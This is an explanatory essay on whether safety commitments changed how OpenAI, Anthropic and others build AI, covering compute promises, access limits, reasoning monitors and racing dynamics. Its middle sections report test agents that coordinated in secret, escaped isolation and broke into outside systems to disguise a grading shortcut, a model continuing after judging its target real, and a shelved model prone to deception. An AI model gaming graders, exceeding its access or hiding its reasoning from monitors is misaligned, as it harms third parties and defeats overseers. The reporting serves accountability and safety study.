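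Commercial pressure alone would probably not have produced Scientist AI, because the design gives up the autonomy that companies are selling. Scientist AI is therefore a clearer example than human feedback of safety concerns leading researchers to a different design. Whether the design leads to a different product depends on results that LawZero doesn't yet have.

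## AI companies founded or reorganised around safety

LawZero doesn't yet sell anything, but several companies that train leading models have also said safety is central to their work. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic to study safety on the most capable models, and then, in 2023, OpenAI promised a large share of its computing power to safety research. Both companies have held back models they could have sold. But they train their models in similar ways, and in 2026 both companies' agents broke into other organisations' computers during tests.

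### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work out how people could control superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than any human. *Introducing Superalignment* (OpenAI, 2023) gave the team four years to solve the main technical problems. It acknowledged that learning from human feedback would stop working once people could no longer judge a model's output. The team therefore planned to build an AI that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then use vast amounts of computing to expand that research. It would check its methods by deliberately training misaligned models and seeing whether its tests caught them.

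In July 2023, OpenAI promised safety work "20% of the compute we've secured to date", spread over four years. The promise did not cover compute it secured later. Suppose OpenAI had 100,000 chips in the first year and doubled the number every year. It would have 1.5 million chip-years of computing over the four years. If the promise meant 20,000 chips for the whole period, safety work would get 80,000 chip-years, or about 5% of the total. If it meant 20,000 chip-years altogether, safety work would get just over 1%.

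*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that OpenAI's Superalignment team never learned which way of calculating the 20% applied. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it never received anything close to that share. It got much less through the ordinary quarterly budget, and managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips. In May 2024 the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining 25 or so members to other work.

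Kahn's sources were anonymous, but Leike complained publicly that the team had struggled for computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's questions. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, answered Leike by promising to test the models in development more closely, with less emphasis on theories about future ones.

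Most of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Altman and staff forced the board to bring Altman back. One said it had existed from the start. Either way, the team depended heavily on one senior person to argue for its budget. It published a study in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but lacked the chips for more ambitious work. OpenAI had announced a new priority without moving the resources, so the episode is weak evidence of what would have happened if it had kept its promise.

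### Anthropic's case for working at the frontier

Dario Amodei, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, founded Anthropic with other former OpenAI staff in 2021. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), the company argues that some safety problems appear only in very capable models, so researchers need such models to study them. Since these models are expensive to train, Anthropic also needs customers and investors. OpenAI makes a similar argument for doing alignment research inside leading companies, though it has also given $7.5 million to a fund for independent researchers.

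Christiano's research on human feedback supports this argument, since it turned out to need much larger models than he had expected. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that progress on alignment has been closely tied to general progress in AI. But the argument also gives a safety company a reason to build nearly everything its rivals build. It has to keep up with them to have the models it wants to study, and keeping up makes it another competitor whose releases they feel they must match.

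Anthropic's products are much like OpenAI's, since both companies sell chatbots and coding agents based on large language models. The clearest difference in 2026 was how Anthropic released a model that was unusually good at hacking.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

In April 2026 Anthropic gave up sales by limiting access to Claude Mythos Preview, saying that the model's hacking ability had jumped. It gave the model to selected organisations so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software first. A review of the public evidence that June by the research group Epoch AI, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, at least partly supported Anthropic's concern. It found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting flaws, though its practical advantage in finding them was less clear.

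Models of this class didn't stay restricted for long. In June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. In November it released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which use the same underlying model. According to Anthropic's announcement, Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos.

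Anthropic can sell one model under two names because only the safeguards differ, so the safety is mostly add-on. In Hendrycks and Mazeika's terms, restricting access reduces exposure, and giving defenders access first reduces vulnerability. The hazard is still in the model, so anyone who stole the weights would get it too.

A model that had never learned to exploit software, however, would be less useful to people who repair software, and Anthropic would have had to remove much ordinary programming knowledge as well. Controlling access is a reasonable choice for an ability that defenders need as much as attackers, but it works only while the controls are switched on.

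### Agents that broke into real systems

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents it was testing on hacking exercises had escaped from an isolated system and broken into Hugging Face. Lu and Bengio summarise later investigations by OpenAI and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. The agents were supposed to work separately, but by May they were leaving one another notes in a shared service. In all, some 1,200 agents sent one another over 70,000 messages and files, and around 700 of them joined the attack.

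The agents had found a shortcut that gave the right answers without the required work. They expected a grader to inspect their activity records and reject those answers, so they broke into Hugging Face, mainly to learn how to make the results look legitimate. The grader in fact checked only the answers. The attack is an extreme example of the reward-seeking that Højmark and colleagues measured.

OpenAI noticed some of the unauthorised messages in late May but did not recognise the wider risk. Testing continued until security monitoring prompted a broader investigation on 19 July.

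Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the test machines online. This makes their behaviour easier to excuse than that of OpenAI's agents, but not fully excusable, because one older model carried on after concluding that its target was probably real. A newer model reached the same conclusion and stopped. That may mean Anthropic's training had improved, although one case is very little evidence.

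Gioino (2026) reports in *'We can't trust them completely'* that both companies had run these tests without their usual safeguards. Evaluators sometimes switch safeguards off to find out the most a model can do. The incidents therefore show a weakness of add-on safety that customers wouldn't normally see. A company may use its own model for months without the protections it considers necessary for everyone else.

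OpenAI paused training twice within three months, the second time in September after another escape. Both companies also gave outsiders access. In October, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and in November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research and two other groups to work inside the company. Few companies in any industry give outsiders so much access. These changes in supervision are substantial, but they don't change how either company builds a model, and a company with no special interest in safety might have made some of them too after such public failures.

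Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in August, thinks Anthropic was partly lucky to have had no incident as severe as the attack on Hugging Face. He argues in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that competition leads every leading company to spend too little on safety.

### Keeping a model's reasoning readable

Investigators learned much about these incidents from what the agents wrote to themselves. Before the Hugging Face attack, one agent noted that breaking into outside systems went beyond its task, then added, "Peers doing it. We should continue."

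Reasoning models write out a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps, before they act or answer. OpenAI tries to reward only the results, without rewarding or penalising the reasoning. If it penalised suspicious thoughts, a model could learn to stop writing them down while still acting on them. Pachocki explains that when OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, it hid the chain of thought from users to avoid pressure to supervise the reasoning. A secondary purpose was to stop competitors from training their own models on it.

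This is one of the best examples of safety influencing design at a leading company, because the rule applies to training itself. Researchers at other companies also saw its value. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), which had co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, described readable reasoning as a "fragile opportunity" for safety.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced 13 tests of how well a second model, the monitor, can predict a model's behaviour. In one kind of test, researchers change something in the model's surroundings, such as adding a hint, and ask whether the monitor can tell that this changed the answer. The score is a standard measure called G-mean²:

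score = share of positive cases the monitor catches × share of negative cases it clears

A monitor that catches 80% of cheating and clears 90% of honest work scores 0.72. One that flags everything catches all the cheating but clears no honest work, so it scores 0.

Monitors that read the reasoning did far better than those that saw only actions and answers. Models that reasoned for longer were also easier to monitor. OpenAI found that it could often replace a large model that reasoned briefly with a smaller one that reasoned for longer. The smaller model would be easier to monitor and nearly as capable, but would use more computing. OpenAI calls this extra computing a "monitorability tax", which is a kind of alignment tax.

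Companies may soon have to decide whether to give up some performance to keep their models' reasoning visible. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and safety researchers noticed that it seemed to reason less in visible text, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*. The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* attributed the change to a technique that had improved the model's performance. *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026) says that OpenAI disputes that report. OpenAI accepts that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models but says that this wasn't intentional.

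OpenAI now expects models' chains of thought to become harder to monitor. In December 2025, it found that reinforcement learning did not significantly damage their readability in two large training runs. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) is more pessimistic. It reports that better pretraining and some changes in architecture help models solve problems without writing anything down, and that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can make a model better at controlling what it writes. Both findings rest on indirect measures, but both suggest that monitoring will become harder.

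Readable reasoning would probably have appeared without any concern for safety. Chains of thought made models more capable, and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot also released models with visible reasoning. OpenAI's concern for safety led it to protect this useful by-product, which it could do with little sacrifice as long as the best models needed to write down their reasoning. Pachocki says Astra is significantly better aligned than the model before it. That may be true, but the claim is harder to check when a model writes down less of its reasoning.

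### A cancelled model and three dismissals

Within two weeks in autumn 2026, OpenAI gave people reasons both to trust and to doubt its commitment to safety. On 28 September it confirmed that it wouldn't release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model hadn't met its safety standard (Ray, 2026, in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model was more prone to deception than earlier ones and more likely to go beyond its instructions in order to finish a task.

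In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) credits OpenAI for the cancellation but argues that a private company shouldn't make such decisions alone. The cancellation delayed OpenAI only briefly, because GPT-6.2 Astra was available by mid-November, but it is still good evidence that a safety test can stop a product at a leading company. A commercial explanation is less convincing here than for human feedback, although businesses don't want a deceptive agent either.

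On 9 October OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who had all worked on the 2025 paper about readable reasoning before joining the company. OpenAI said they had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides' accounts.

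Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable, and the researchers' letter says he removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety before its near-term interests.

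OpenAI didn't publish details of the alleged breach, so outsiders can't judge who is right. Even if the dismissals were justified, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell an evaluator, one of the fears raised in the letter. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left by early October. Digital Market Reports quotes him calling the company's culture "broken". It also quotes OpenAI's reply that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary.

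### How the two companies compare

If Anthropic's founding purpose made a large difference, it should be visible in comparisons with OpenAI. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) used a language model to classify the titles of 86 Anthropic blog posts, 59 OpenAI posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers. The share about safety was falling at Anthropic, rising at OpenAI and rising slightly at DeepMind.

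This measure is crude because a title is a poor guide to what a team did, and a blog post might represent a week's work or a year's. Anthropic's share could also have fallen because it had more products to write about, even if its safety team kept growing. But the result suggests that Anthropic's reputation comes in large part from its early years.

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index uses expert reviewers and covers more than publications. Its grades for the two companies also converged during 2025.

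| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Safety's share of publications, to 2025 | Falling | Rising |
| AI Safety Index, July 2025 | C+ | C |
| AI Safety Index, December 2025 | C+ | C+ |
| Model held back in 2026 | Mythos Preview (limited access) | GPT-6.1 Astra (cancelled) |
| Organisations breached during tests, as disclosed by early October 2026 | Three | At least two |

The last row needs some caution, since OpenAI's agents planned their attack together and most of Anthropic's thought they were in an exercise.

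The training methods are similar too. Pachocki describes two main ways companies currently align models. The first is to reward a model for following written principles, which OpenAI calls a "spec" and Anthropic a "constitution". This works well in ordinary cases but may not carry over to unfamiliar ones. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, followed a rule against manipulating people but broke other rules. The second is to use pretraining to give a model good tendencies, as Tice's experiments did. Pachocki warns that long training on very hard objectives can then teach the model to twist its good-sounding reasoning to reach the goal.

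Some of the convergence between Anthropic and its rivals could be due to Anthropic's influence. A company that publishes its methods and hires from the same pool of researchers may raise standards at its rivals, in which case comparing them would underestimate its effect. Alternatively, the companies may have responded to the same customers and accidents. The publication counts and grades can't distinguish these explanations.

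### Two other ways to put safety first

A month after leaving OpenAI, Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence to try to escape commercial pressure altogether. The company promised to make only one product, a safe superintelligence, and to sell nothing before then. This removes the temptation to rush out a chatbot, but also the chance to learn from everyday failures, as Google's Android team did. Sutskever seems to have recognised some of this difficulty, since he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that he now placed more importance on releasing AI gradually. The company had released no product by then, so it offered no evidence of whether its approach led to a different design.

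Microsoft took a more conventional approach in September 2026 with a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* reports that the code puts human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. The code forbids almost exactly what OpenAI's agents did: a model must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules.

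Microsoft had not yet used the draft code in training, but it intends a revised version to guide development from 2027. The rule about failing will be hard to teach, because training that rewards completed tasks encourages the opposite. Unlike Weld and Etzioni's planner, a language model would have to learn to refuse, and it might learn to do so only in situations like those in training.

### Why competitors take risks they dislike

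Many people at these companies say they would prefer to develop AI more slowly. According to Thompson's *AI Safety Is Having a Moment* (2026), more than 1,000 people, including Amodei and Pachocki, signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026. The letter warned that AI development could accelerate beyond people's ability to control the results. Thompson observes that most people who sign such letters then go back to building more powerful AI.

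A company can be sincere about safety and still skimp on precautions when it faces competition. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman use a simple mathematical model to show how this can happen. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. Each team values a safe win at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe win at 1 − *e*, where *e* (enmity) is how much the team minds losing.

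Suppose two teams know each other's capability, the leader is ahead by 0.2, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, the follower can win by choosing just under 0.4, which is worth almost 0.4 to it. Letting the leader win is worth only 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so the follower cuts its precautions and overtakes. If the leader chooses 0.4 instead, the follower would have to go below 0.2 to win, while losing is worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so it no longer gains by overtaking.

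More generally, if the lead is Δ, the follower has no reason to overtake as long as *s* − Δ ≤ (1 − *e*)*s*. The highest safety level the leader can choose without being overtaken is therefore Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1, and the chance of disaster is 1 minus that level.

| Leader's advantage | Enmity 0.25 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 60% | 80% |
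| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 50% |

A close race is dangerous even if both teams want to avoid disaster, and the danger grows the more each team dislikes the other winning. Armstrong and colleagues also found that adding teams can increase the danger. Giving teams more information about one another's capabilities can too, because a team that knows it is only just behind has a clear reason to cut corners.

People who found a safety-focused company because they distrust the existing ones add a team to the race, and they have unusually strong reasons to mind losing. Yoshua Bengio writes that each American company claims to be the only one that would use the technology morally. In the model, that belief makes every team take more risks.

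The model leaves out a lot, though. It assumes that precautions always slow a team down, but training with human feedback made AI models easier to sell. It has a single winner, while OpenAI and Anthropic have repeatedly overtaken each other. It also has no government or agreement to enforce a limit. Benton wants companies to disclose more about their progress. In the model, this could worsen the race, but in reality it might help, because enforcing a limit on progress requires being able to see that progress. He adds that companies agreeing among themselves to slow down could currently face antitrust claims.

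The racing model is most useful for explaining why a sincere commitment to safety can have so little effect. It also suggests why OpenAI and Anthropic have been willing to delay a release by weeks or months, which uses up part of a lead, but not to stop, which would let a competitor win.

### Whether safety staff should leave

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who worked on training new models, resigned from Anthropic. He had moved there from OpenAI because of Anthropic's reputation for safety, but concluded that neither company was acting responsibly. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that researchers had left with such warnings before, but this time important colleagues who stayed agreed in public. One was Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment science.

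A month later, in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) asked others to follow Coxon. He accepts that staff have access to information and resources that outsiders lack. But he argues that safety work inside the companies isn't slowing the race enough, partly because it can conflict with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He also offers his own past as a warning, saying that for years he played down the risks of his research because he wanted to keep doing it, and he suspects that others are doing the same.

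Bengio stands to gain if researchers leave their jobs, since LawZero needs researchers and the letter invites them to join groups like it. His argument about motives is still strong. Someone with a large salary and an interesting job will find it easy to believe that staying is best for the world.

The usual reply is that a less careful person would take the job. Benton heard this often from colleagues, who felt that their companies were trapped. The argument is more convincing for some jobs than others. A company will quickly replace a safety researcher who mainly makes models more pleasant to use, because it needs that work anyway, but it may be glad to leave the post empty if the researcher's work was to look for reasons not to release a model. On that reasoning, safety would suffer most from losing the people who do work that the company wouldn't otherwise pay for.

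OpenAI's record supports both sides. The superalignment team stayed and argued for computing power but got little. However, OpenAI's own safety tests led it to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra, which it might have released if the people who ran those tests had left. Insiders also helped METR investigate the Hugging Face attack, and outsiders could have learned much less without them.

Leaving can also draw public and political attention that quiet work inside a company can't. Thompson reports that Coxon's post received more than 100 million views in a day and that dozens of politicians called for new rules. Each further resignation would probably have less effect, unless so many people left at once that a company struggled to train its next model. Bengio's appeal would be most powerful in that case, but researchers who doubt that others will leave have less reason to leave themselves, just as companies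 have less reason to slow down if they doubt their rivals will.

Researchers also have options besides staying or joining a rival project. Benton left to work for METR, where he can examine several companies' models without helping to build them, but this work depends on the companies' cooperation. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions, and OpenAI can remove confidential information from its assessors' reports and ask them to delay publication.
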